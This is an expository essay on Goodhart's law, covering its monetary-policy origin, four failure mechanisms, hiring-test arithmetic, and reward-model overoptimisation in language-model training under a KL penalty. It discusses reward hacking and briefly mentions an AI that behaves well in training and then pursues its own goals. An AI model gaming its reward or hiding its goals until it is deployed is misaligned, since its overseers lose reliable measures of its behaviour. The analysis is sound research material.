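# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart, and which of them a secondary term in the objective can address

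## Goodhart's law, its four mechanisms, and what a secondary term is

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone uses the measure as a target. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get higher scores without more learning. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy. Economists first applied it to the money supply, and writers on education, management and machine learning have since used it too.

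When a measure fails, people often add a second one, such as a score for ethical conduct or honest intent. Whether the second measure can help depends on why the first one failed, and a measure can fail in several unrelated ways.

### From monetary policy to a general law

At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia printed his paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", the following year. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, describes the sentence as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for money growth to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the definition of money with the steadiest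 past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions chosen as targets.

Bank of England research documents a breakdown of this kind. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), fitted an equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. The equation underpredicted growth in nine of the next ten quarters, and in eight of those nine the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for narrow money, which excludes most of those deposits, had only two errors that large.

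*Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) later explained what had happened to broad money. Until 1971 a cartel of banks fixed the rates on both loans and deposits. The gap between the two rates never changed, so no equation included it. A reform in 1971 ended the cartel, the banks began to compete for deposits, and the gap narrowed. At times it turned negative, and a firm could then profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. Broad money swelled for reasons that had little to do with spending in the wider economy. The old regularity had depended on the gap staying constant.

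The best-known wording of the law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Manheim also thinks that the social scientist Donald Campbell reached the idea before Goodhart did. Strathern's wording suggests people gaming a target, but British firms in 1972 were responding to interest rates, under rules that the authorities had changed, and had no particular wish to mislead the Bank of England about the money supply.

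### Goal, proxy and secondary term

Four symbols are enough to describe most cases. The goal, G, is what the designer of a system wants and cannot measure directly or completely. The proxy, M, is the quantity that the designer measures and optimises in its place. A secondary term, S, is a further measured quantity that the designer adds in order to correct the proxy: an ethics term scores moral acceptability, and an intent term scores fidelity to what the designer meant. The composite objective, C, combines them, in the simplest case as

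C = M + λS,

where λ is the weight on the secondary term. Suppose a basketball coach scores candidates on height (M) and on ball handling (S), with λ at 0.5. A candidate then needs two extra points for handling to make up for one lost point of height. As λ shrinks towards zero the coach is back to height alone, and as it grows height stops mattering.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly the designer optimises the objective. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a regulator who accepts only states of the world where the proxy M exceeds some threshold. A higher threshold means more pressure. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relation between the goal and the proxy to collapse.

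Several later cases concern language models. A model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible response to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, developers sample responses, score them and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model trained on human judgements to predict which responses people will prefer. Best-of-n selection instead samples n responses from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest score. In both procedures, M is the reward model's score and G is the quality the developers actually want. Pressure increases with n in best-of-n selection, and with how far training moves the policy in reinforcement learning.

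### Regressional Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant built on Scott Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which separated four mechanisms and illustrated each with a basketball example. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for high M also selects for the random error in M.

In the model the proxy equals the goal plus noise, M = G + ε. A candidate with a very high score probably has high G and probably also had a lucky draw of ε. If G and ε are independent normal variables that average zero, with variances σ_G² and σ_ε², the expected goal value at a score of m is

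E[G | M = m] = m × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ε²).

With equal variances, a candidate who scores 3 has an expected G of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is expected to be luck. Garrabrant's example is a basketball coach who judges ability by height. Height helps a player, but Garrabrant notes that the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse.

Garrabrant considers this the most benign of the mechanisms and the hardest to avoid. Expected G keeps rising with M, so the coach should still choose the candidate with the highest score, but will get less than the score indicated. A proxy that correlates more closely with the goal reduces this loss, though Manheim and Garrabrant hold that any inexact measure will leave some.

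### Extremal Goodhart

Very high values of M can occur under conditions where its usual relation to G no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A coach with data only on people of ordinary height would have had no warning of these problems.

Garrabrant also gives a geometrical version, in which M and G are positively correlated normal variables and only points inside a large circle around the origin are possible. If you draw a modest number of points at random and keep the one with the highest M, G tends to rise along with M. With an enormous number of draws, the point you keep is close to the edge of the circle where M equals the radius and G is zero, because the boundary now determines the outcome and the correlation no longer matters.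 Without the boundary, the extremal effect disappears and only the regressional shortfall remains.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to this failure. In model insufficiency, the designer has fitted too simple a relation. A straight line may fit well over the observed range because the curved terms are small there, but optimisation then pushes M to where they are large. In a change of regime, the relation itself differs beyond some point, as when G equals M + x up to a boundary and M + y above it. An instrument that reads too low in winds above its design limit produces such a break between measured wind speed and damage. More careful fitting can help with an insufficient model, but it cannot describe a regime from which nobody has data. The British equation for broad money looks like a change of regime, although a reform caused that change and no extreme value was necessary.

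As a remedy, Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with a high M, but not one so high that it lies far outside the region where the designer learned the relation. He mentions regularisation, which penalises extreme or complicated solutions, and quantilisation, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the options instead of taking the best one.

### Causal Goodhart: selecting and intervening

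Causal Goodhart occurs when a designer intervenes to raise M but G does not rise, because M does not cause G. Garrabrant illustrates this by reversing the basketball example, so that height is the goal and skill is the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that height correlates with basketball skill and starts practicing. Practice improves their skill but does not make them taller.

A scout who needs tall people but can only watch them play can get a fairly tall group by picking the best players in the gym. The correlation that misled the person practising is useful to the scout, who chooses among existing people without changing what made them tall or skilful. Garrabrant uses this contrast as a test for causal Goodhart, which disappears if the designer only samples cases with a high M and does nothing to produce them. Regressional and extremal Goodhart remain, so the best player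 in the gym will usually not be the tallest.

Best-of-n is selection in this sense, since it chooses among the policy's responses without changing them. Reinforcement learning is closer to an intervention. If human judges happened to like some feature of good answers, training can add that feature to every answer, good or bad.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three interventions that break the link:

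- The designer may act on a shared cause of M and G. Two school tests correlate partly because both reward skill at taking tests. A teacher who drills that skill may raise both sets of scores, but the differences that remain between pupils come from other sources, and one test becomes a poorer guide to the other.
- The designer may act on an intermediary between G and M. Learning normally produces right answers, and right answers produce marks. A school that hands out the answers gets the marks without the learning.
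- The designer may set the metric itself, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.

None of these requires a mistaken belief about the initial conditions. A planner may know exactly how the wind blows across a plain, then build so many windmills that they slow the wind and make that knowledge outdated.

### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, agents with other goals change what the proxy M measures because they know that someone is using it. For example, aspiring basketball professionals may lie about their height. Garrabrant argues that using a proxy gives such agents a reason to make high M coincide with what they want, which weakens its connection to what the designer wants. He applies the same model to a future AI system that behaves well in training, while it lacks the power to do otherwise, and pursues its own goals afterwards.

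Two subtypes differ in where the agent's motive comes from. One is Campbell's law, which claims that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and distort the process it was supposed to monitor. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of it, the agent has its own goal from the start and selects cases before the designer does. Let M = G + X, where X is error, and let A be the agent's private gain. The agent puts forward cases in which A × X is high. If X averages zero and is unrelated to A, this screening does nothing for the agent across the whole population, because a high product can come from two large negative numbers as easily as from two large positive ones. The designer then keeps only cases with high M, which mostly have positive X. Among those, a high product means a high A, so the designer's selection produces the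 private gain the agent wanted.

In the cobra effect, the designer's reward adds M to whatever the agent already wanted, and the agent finds a cause of M that the designer had ignored. The name comes from a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An incentive can also do harm when agents find no such cause and just select harder on M, because this causes regressional or extremal effects that the designer's own mild pressure would not have produced.

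Garrabrant thinks adversarial Goodhart is the main mechanism behind the original law. The British record only partly supports this. Firms did exploit the system by borrowing money to deposit it, but they did so to profit from a gap in interest rates, and distorted the statistic as a side effect.

### Objections and a regrouping

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post written in reply, disputes whether regressional Goodhart belongs in the taxonomy at all. If seven-footers are on average better basketball players than people who are 6 feet 3, then height is as imperfect a guide after the coach uses it as it was before. On this view, the term “Goodhart” should cover only failures beyond the irreducible error of an imperfect measure. The post does grant that people may underestimate how much error even a strong correlation leaves at the top of the range.

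The objection is a fair reading of Goodhart's sentence, but it matters less to someone choosing an objective. The shortfall occurs whatever it is called, and it is the only kind of failure that a second measurement can clearly reduce.

Another complaint is that "adversarial" covers too much, and the same post tries to divide it. A badly designed incentive may have its maximum in the wrong place, or it may have the right maximum but reward moves in the wrong direction on the way there. An example of the second is a tax of 10 per cent on incomes up to a threshold and 15 per cent on the whole of any income above it, which gives people near the threshold a reason to earn less. Executives who inflate their company's reported earnings to collect a bonus are a different case, because they corrupt the information itself.

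The post also points out that the scheme defines adversarial Goodhart by the presence of agents and the other types mostly by statistics, so it is hard to show that the categories are exclusive or complete. Its author largely accepts this. In a reply, Manheim agreed that the adversarial category was the least clear and added that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. A case can therefore be both adversarial and extremal, since the adversarial label identifies who is responsible and the other labels describe how the relation between proxy and goal broke.

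*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (Mateusz, 2025) treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram that runs from an intervention to a target and from the target to its measurement. An error of structure is a mistake about what causes what. Drug researchers may have made one if the protein plaques they attacked in Alzheimer's disease turn out to be a symptom of it. An error of function is a mistake about the shape of a relation. Doctors made one when they advised parents to keep small children away from allergens, which kept the children's immune systems from learning to tolerate them. An error of randomness is a mistake about the spread of chance events, such as assuming that very severe accidents are rarer than they are. Each error can arise because the designer learned the wrong thing, because the world changed afterwards, or because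 the designer's own action disrupted the relation.

Garrabrant's four types fit this scheme imperfectly. Causal Goodhart becomes an error of structure, extremal Goodhart a special case of an error of function, and adversarial Goodhart a case of the world changing between learning and acting. Regressional Goodhart becomes an intervention that affects the measurement directly, bypassing the target. This description fits poorly when a coach picks tall players, because the coach doesn't intervene on anything. Garrabrant's types are still more convenient for sorting cases, but the regrouping adds the premise that a designer who knew all the relevant relations, and could compute with them, would have no Goodhart problem. On that premise, a secondary term that corrects a proxy has to make up for some particular piece of missing knowledge.

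### What a secondary term can do

The secondary term may measure the same thing as M a second time. For example, two scouts rate the same player, and the coach adds their ratings. If the scouts' errors are independent and equally large, averaging the ratings halves the error variance. In the earlier example, where luck made up half of a high score, the expected share of real ability rises from one half to two thirds.

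A secondary term may instead measure a part of G that M omits. Manheim gives the example of a school scored half on reading and half on arithmetic, so that science, art and physical education don't count. Even a crude measure, such as hours of art teaching, reduces the incentive to cancel those classes. Most ethics terms are meant to work this way, so they need not correlate with M.

A secondary term may also limit how far optimisation goes without containing any information about which outcomes are good. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses a case in which a statistician publishes a formula that predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, from people's characteristics. People then alter those characteristics to improve their predictions. If changing a characteristic by an amount a costs a person ca²/2, and the formula gives it a weight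 of β, the person changes it by β/c and inflates the prediction by β²/c, so doubling the weight quadruples the inflation. Statisticians often add a penalty on the sum of squared weights to keep a formula from fitting chance patterns in the data, and here the penalty also curbs manipulation, though crudely. A statistician who knows the costs can do better by subtracting the expected inflation from every prediction. This restores accuracy, although people still bear the cost of manipulation that no longer gains them anything.

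Limits can fail too. Manheim recommends paying salespeople for reaching a set figure instead of for every extra sale, but he also notes that when rules capped the working hours of airline crews, airlines came to treat the cap as a target.

For any proposed S, we should ask what information about G it adds to M. For example, measuring a player's height again with a second tape measure can correct a misreading, but it doesn't show whether the player can pass.

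It also matters whether the errors in S stay independent of the errors in M under optimisation pressure, which independence in old data does not guarantee. Two scouts who make unrelated mistakes about ordinary players may both overrate the same showy player, and a search for the highest combined rating will tend to select him. Manheim warns that extra measures achieve little if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, adding tests in more subjects does not stop pupils from cheating. The composite is therefore a new proxy with its own weaknesses.

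Finally, the people being ranked may be able to influence S. A player who lies about his height on one form can lie about his skill on another. Garrabrant suggests keeping proxies secret from the people they rank, but Manheim notes that people gradually work out a secret proxy by seeing who gets rewarded, and that managers whose own standing depends on the results have a reason to reveal the details. For a different purpose, Garrabrant also suggests using a second proxy to check results instead of adding it to the objective.

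## Hiring with an ability test and an integrity test: random error

Employers often screen applicants with a test of general mental ability, which covers reasoning with words, numbers and shapes. Some add an integrity test, a questionnaire about honesty, attitudes to theft and past misconduct. Here the goal G is how well a person will do the job, the ability score is the proxy M, and the integrity score is an ethics term S. Even if nobody cheats, random error is enough to make the people hired perform worse on average than their ability scores suggest, and simple arithmetic shows how much worse.

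### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose G is normally distributed across applicants with mean 0 and variance 1, and M equals G plus independent normal error with variance 3. M then has variance 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with G, which is somewhat higher than current estimates for any single hiring test.

The employer hires the top 1 per cent by M. In a normal distribution, the top 1 per cent average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of M is 2, so the people hired have an average score of 5.33. G accounts for a quarter of the variance in M, so by the regressional formula given earlier, their expected G is a quarter of that score, or 1.33. The other 4.0 is random error.

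As with the two scouts, averaging in an independent second reading of the same quality halves the error variance. If the two errors correlate at 0.8, the second reading barely helps:

| Score used to pick the top 1 per cent | Correlation with G | Expected score | Expected G | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.50 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| Average of two, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.52 | 5.13 | 1.39 | 3.74 |
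| Average of two, independent errors | 0.63 | 4.21 | 1.69 | 2.53 |
| Average of ten, independent errors | 0.88 | 3.04 | 2.34 | 0.70 |

If v is the error variance left in the score, the expected G of the people hired is 2.67/√(1 + v) and the gap is 2.67v/√(1 + v). With n independent readings, v equals 3/n, so the gap shrinks as n grows but never closes. Stricter selection widens it. An employer who hires the top 0.1 per cent on one reading gets an expected G of 1.68 and a gap of about 5.1. In this example, adding a second independent reading and hiring the top 1 per cent gives almost exactly the same expected G as being ten times as selective on one reading.

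Averaging more readings helps less when their errors are correlated. If every pair of errors correlates at 0.8, the average of even an unlimited number of readings has an error variance of 2.4, and expected G cannot exceed 1.45, whereas with independent errors it could approach 2.67. Two interviewers who compare notes before scoring, or who both warm to confident speakers, tend to make correlated errors. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026), a paper on software hiring, cites personnel psychologists' advice to reduce such noise by splitting the judgement into parts, agreeing on standards in advance and combining independent evaluations.

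### The optimizer's curse and shrinkage

Decision analysts call the gap between score and result the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006). The paper showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are right on average across all the options.

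In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With thirty such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.0.

The problem shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. When they are one unit apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. When they are three units apart, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the article. The original article gave an expected disappointment of only 0.22 at one unit because of an error in the simulation.

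Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The decision-maker starts with a belief about how value varies among options and pulls each estimate towards the average, moving noisier estimates further. In the hiring model this means dividing every score by four. A score of 5.33 becomes a prediction of 1.33, and the people hired no longer disappoint on average.

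They are, however, the same people, because dividing every score by four leaves the order unchanged. So when all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage corrects the employer's expectations but doesn't increase G. The correction can still help the employer decide, for instance, whether the best applicant is worth the salary.

Shrinkage can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one interviewer gives Ann a 5, while six independent interviewers give Ben an average of 3. Ann's score has an error variance of 3 and shrinks to 5/4 = 1.25. Ben's has an error variance of 0.5 and shrinks to 3/1.5 = 2.0, so the employer should prefer Ben. Here shrinkage works like a secondary term that penalizes uncertainty, and it raises the expected quality of the person hired. The order can also change if the employer has reason to shrink two applicants towards different averages, for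 example because one took a training course whose graduates have usually done well.

All of this depends on the starting belief. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) is about companies that launch whichever product changes scored best in online experiments. It warns that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the starting belief, and arguably more so after selection. Dividing by a fixed number also assumes normal errors, and would leave the highest scores too high if the errors were heavy-tailed.

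### What the integrity test adds

Personnel psychologists judge a test by its validity, the correlation between test scores and later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. For two decades the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which drew on meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones). The summary put the validity of ability tests at 0.51 and of integrity tests at 0.41. Of the methods an employer could add to an ability test, integrity tests gave the largest improvement. *Stronger Together*, a review of research on intelligence and careers, reports that improvement as 27 per cent.

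The validity R of the best weighted combination of two tests depends on their separate validities, r₁ and r₂, and on the correlation between them, r₁₂:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

If the two tests have validities of 0.51 and 0.41 and are uncorrelated, R is 0.65, which is 27 per cent above 0.51. The published gain therefore implies that applicants' ability scores are almost unrelated to their integrity scores.

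Estimates of these validities have since fallen. Current employees usually vary less than applicants, which hides part of a test's predictive power, so researchers adjust their correlations upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that many of these adjustments were far too large. About 80 per cent of the studies had tested current employees, who had seldom been hired on the test in question, and researchers had corrected the results with figures from studies of applicants. The revision lowered most average validities by 0.10 to 0.20. Their follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), gives a validity of 0.31 for both ability tests and integrity tests.

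If the tests are still unrelated, the formula now gives a combined validity of 0.44. The pair predicts less well than in the 1998 figures, but the relative gain from adding the integrity test has risen to 41 per cent. The combined validity is not very sensitive to the correlation between the tests. It would be 0.40 if they correlated at 0.2, and 0.36 if they correlated at 0.5.

An employer who hires the top 1 per cent on ability alone gets people who are, on average, 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in ability and average in integrity. Their expected performance is 0.83 standard deviations above the mean. Hiring the top 1 per cent on the sum of the two standardised scores gets people who average 1.88 standard deviations above the mean on each. Their expected performance rises to 1.17 standard deviations above the mean, because the gain in integrity outweighs the loss in ability.

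Very little of this gain comes from averaging out noise. Suppose two sittings of the same ability test correlate at 0.9. By the same formula, a second sitting would raise validity from 0.31 to 0.32, and endless further sittings would raise it only to 0.33. The integrity test raises it to 0.44 because it measures something the ability test leaves out. As Sackett and colleagues note, job performance can include not only doing the assigned tasks but also helping colleagues and refraining from theft or other misconduct, and researchers have traditionally found that ability predicts the tasks better than the other parts. If an employer uses only an ability test, a new recruit's honesty is part of the random error. The integrity test gives the employer some information about that honesty, which repeating the ability test could not do.

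How much a secondary term adds also depends on what the objective already contains. Sackett and colleagues combined six methods, including structured interviews (in which every applicant gets the same questions) and scored records of applicants' past experience. In the best weighting, integrity now gets 0.28 and ability 0.23. Dropping the ability test lowers the set's validity from 0.61 to 0.56, whereas the older figures implied a fall from 0.66 to 0.46. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024), a later analysis of the same six methods, also concluded that leaving out ability tests generally reduces validity little or not at all.

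Cucina and Hayes dispute the lower figure for ability in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*. They argue that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance, and that the validity of ability tests is still near 0.5 when researchers observe or simulate the work. In a large US Army project, ability correlated only 0.15 with a factor drawn from supervisors' and colleagues' ratings, but 0.65 with a broader measure of soldiering proficiency that included job-knowledge and hands-on tests. Sackett and colleagues had already cautioned that hands-on tests show what people can do while someone is watching, which may differ from what they do all year. Cucina and Hayes doubt this, because people who know a test is only for research may not try their hardest.

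This dispute also affects the integrity test, because the supervisor's rating is itself a proxy for G. An employer who mainly needs radios repaired correctly should give ability more weight than the ratings suggest, and one who mainly fears theft should give it less.

The validity of integrity tests also varies widely around its average of 0.31. The standard deviation across settings is 0.20, and in about one setting in ten the validity is below 0.05. Suppose an employer in a setting where the validity is 0.05 weights the two tests equally because their average validities are equal. If the tests are unrelated, the composite has a validity of (0.31 + 0.05)/√2, or 0.25, which is worse than the ability test alone. With equal weights, the integrity test helps only if its validity is above about 0.13, and below that it mostly adds noise.

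### When the error stops being random

Whether integrity tests clear that bar depends partly on whose studies one believes. The figure of 0.31 is the average of two conflicting estimates, about 0.44 and about 0.18.

The higher estimate, the 0.41 that Schmidt and Hunter used, comes from *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993), which pooled 665 validity coefficients. Much of this evidence was unpublished and came from the companies that sell the tests, which was one reason for a new meta-analysis of 104 studies, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012). It found an average validity for job performance of 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. If an integrity test with a validity of 0.27 were added with equal weight to an ability test with a validity of 0.31,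 the composite would have a validity of 0.41. If the integrity test's validity were 0.12, the composite's would be 0.30, slightly lower than that of the ability test alone.

The publishers responded quickly in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They said the new results confirmed that the tests are related to misconduct at work, and attributed the study's more cautious conclusions to its limited scope. Defenders of the 1993 analysis objected that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had used only part of the available data and had counted some scales that are not integrity tests. They added that a difference between publishers' results and other researchers' results does not prove bias, since their studies may differ in other ways.

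Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 per cent of the studies from the 1993 analysis that they could obtain met their inclusion criteria. Sackett and Schmitt examined both analyses and the replies in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (2012), but could not explain why the results differed.

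If publishers tended to report the studies that came out well, the optimizer's curse would apply to the evidence for the test as well as to the applicants. An employer could then reasonably shrink the published figure before choosing λ.

A second contrast in the 2012 data is harder to attribute to disagreement over which studies to include. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that integrity tests predicted misconduct at work with a validity of 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.11 when other people reported it and 0.15 when researchers used company records. Poor records may explain part of the difference, since employers never discover much employee theft. But someone who exaggerates their honesty on the integrity test will probably do so again when asked about stealing. The two answers then agree for reasons unrelated to conduct, which makes the test look more accurate than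 it is.

Applicants want the job, so they have more reason than current employees to give a flattering picture of themselves. Evidence on how much they fake is mostly indirect. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report, found that studies of current employees may overstate how well integrity tests predict misconduct among applicants, although validities stayed positive across situations. Sackett and colleagues list incentives to fake and motivation to do well on the test among the differences between studies of employees and studies of applicants. Faking would produce such an overstatement, but other differences between the two groups could too.

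If every applicant fakes the integrity test and inflates their score by the same amount, the ranking does not change. If the amount varies but is unrelated to honesty, it adds random error, and the noise model still applies. The model fails if less honest applicants inflate their scores more. Let I be an applicant's true integrity, measured from the average, and suppose faking shifts each score by −kI, which raises the scores of people below average relative to those above it. The score is then (1 − k)I plus noise. The weight on true integrity is halved at k = 0.5, and only noise remains at k = 1. If k is above 1, an employer who selects for high scores is selecting for dishonesty.

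A longer questionnaire would average out the noise in this score but would not change k. A second integrity test would help little if the same applicants faked that one too. An employer can measure k only by comparing applicants' scores with later conduct that someone else has recorded.

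## Training on a learned reward with a distance penalty: breakdown at the extremes

In the hiring example, stricter selection on a noisy score always raised the expected quality of the people hired, though by less than you would predict from their scores. But training a language model on a reward model past a certain point makes its responses worse.

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of responses. Most of those responses are typical of the policy before this training. Developers therefore usually add a secondary term that charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

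C = (average M) − λ × KL.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the responses the new policy gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a new policy gives only the better half of the old responses, in the same proportions as before. Each is now twice as likely, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A policy that kept only the worse half would receive the same penalty, because the term doesn't account for ethics or what the designer meant.

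### How the true score rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the decline in an artificial setting, because human comparisons are expensive. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its scores served as the goal G. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90 per cent of those labels. The researchers then optimised a policy from OpenAI's GPT-3 series against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

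The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, the curves were close to

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and
- R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the early rise and β the later decline. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Under that formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the second formula, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

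With larger proxy models, β was smaller, so the gold score fell more slowly. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy started with better responses and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so equal KL divergence does not imply equal optimisation pressure under the two methods.

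The KL penalty helped little in these experiments. It stopped the policy at a shorter distance, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it, so a developer could have achieved the same gold score by stopping training early. The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding could depend on the training settings.

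They also matched their formulas to the four Goodhart mechanisms. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the gold score starts out rising less steeply. They interpreted this difference in slope as regressional Goodhart. Random error of the kind in the hiring example cannot produce a peak, so they attributed the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart. In this account, training moves the policy to responses unlike those the proxy model learned from, where its scores are less reliable. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like the regressional kind in their data, and they thought the models were too weak for the adversarial kind. This reading is plausible, but the curves alone are not enough to tell which mechanism produced them. The gold model is also a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose in comparisons and what they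 want.

### What later measurements changed

A decline in the true reward is common but far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect proxies for a true reward in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random decision problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases.

Their explanation is geometric. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. If the directions for M and G are less than 90 degrees apart, moving towards higher M almost always raises G at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn to stay inside the solid, and the new direction may lower G. Something similar happens at the edge of the circle in Garrabrant's geometrical example. The researchers derive a rule for stopping training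 before G can fall, but following it means missing some gains that further training might have brought.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines at high KL for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a family of methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons.

Better accuracy on ordinary data may not help either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with language models judging which of two drafts was better. Some judges reasoned in writing before answering, while others answered directly. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with a larger gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every size tested. Yet the direct judges produced policies with higher peak gold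 ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. In the main experiment, the policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a policy trained with the same kind of judge, but without the judge's specialised training, was rated 542.

The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and the gold judge answered directly, so it may have favoured judges that did the same. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the drop from 803 to 501 shows that a judge's good score on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to how it behaves once training has changed the policy.

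How far a developer can safely optimise against a reward model depends on how much preference data the model learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. In its theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000, therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 40 per cent. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, since a smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

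Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the predicted formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores, although a plain logarithm fit almost as well. They tested best-of-n selection and a mathematical idealisation of reinforcement learning, but have not yet tested actual policy training or human preferences.

### When a tiny distance permits an enormous error

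All of these results treat KL divergence as a reasonable measure of how far a policy can go wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this assumption can fail completely. Let the proxy score be M = G + error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. If the proxy scores of the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If G is light-tailed, that policy may be no better than the starting one, because error can account for all of the increase in the proxy score.

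For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t of 1 or more. An error above one million then has a probability of one in a trillion. Now change the policy so that such responses make up 0.001 of its output, and leave the proportions among all other responses as they were. These responses alone add at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average proxy score, and in fact about 2,000, because errors above one million average two million under this distribution. The responses have become a billion times as likely, but KL counts only the logarithm of that ratio:

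KL = 0.001 × ln(1,000,000,000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats.

If the error is unrelated to G, the average G has not changed. For the penalty to outweigh the gain, λ would have to exceed about 100,000. Even that would not be enough, because a policy that puts a probability of one in a million on errors above one billion again gains about 2,000, at a distance of less than 0.00003 nats.

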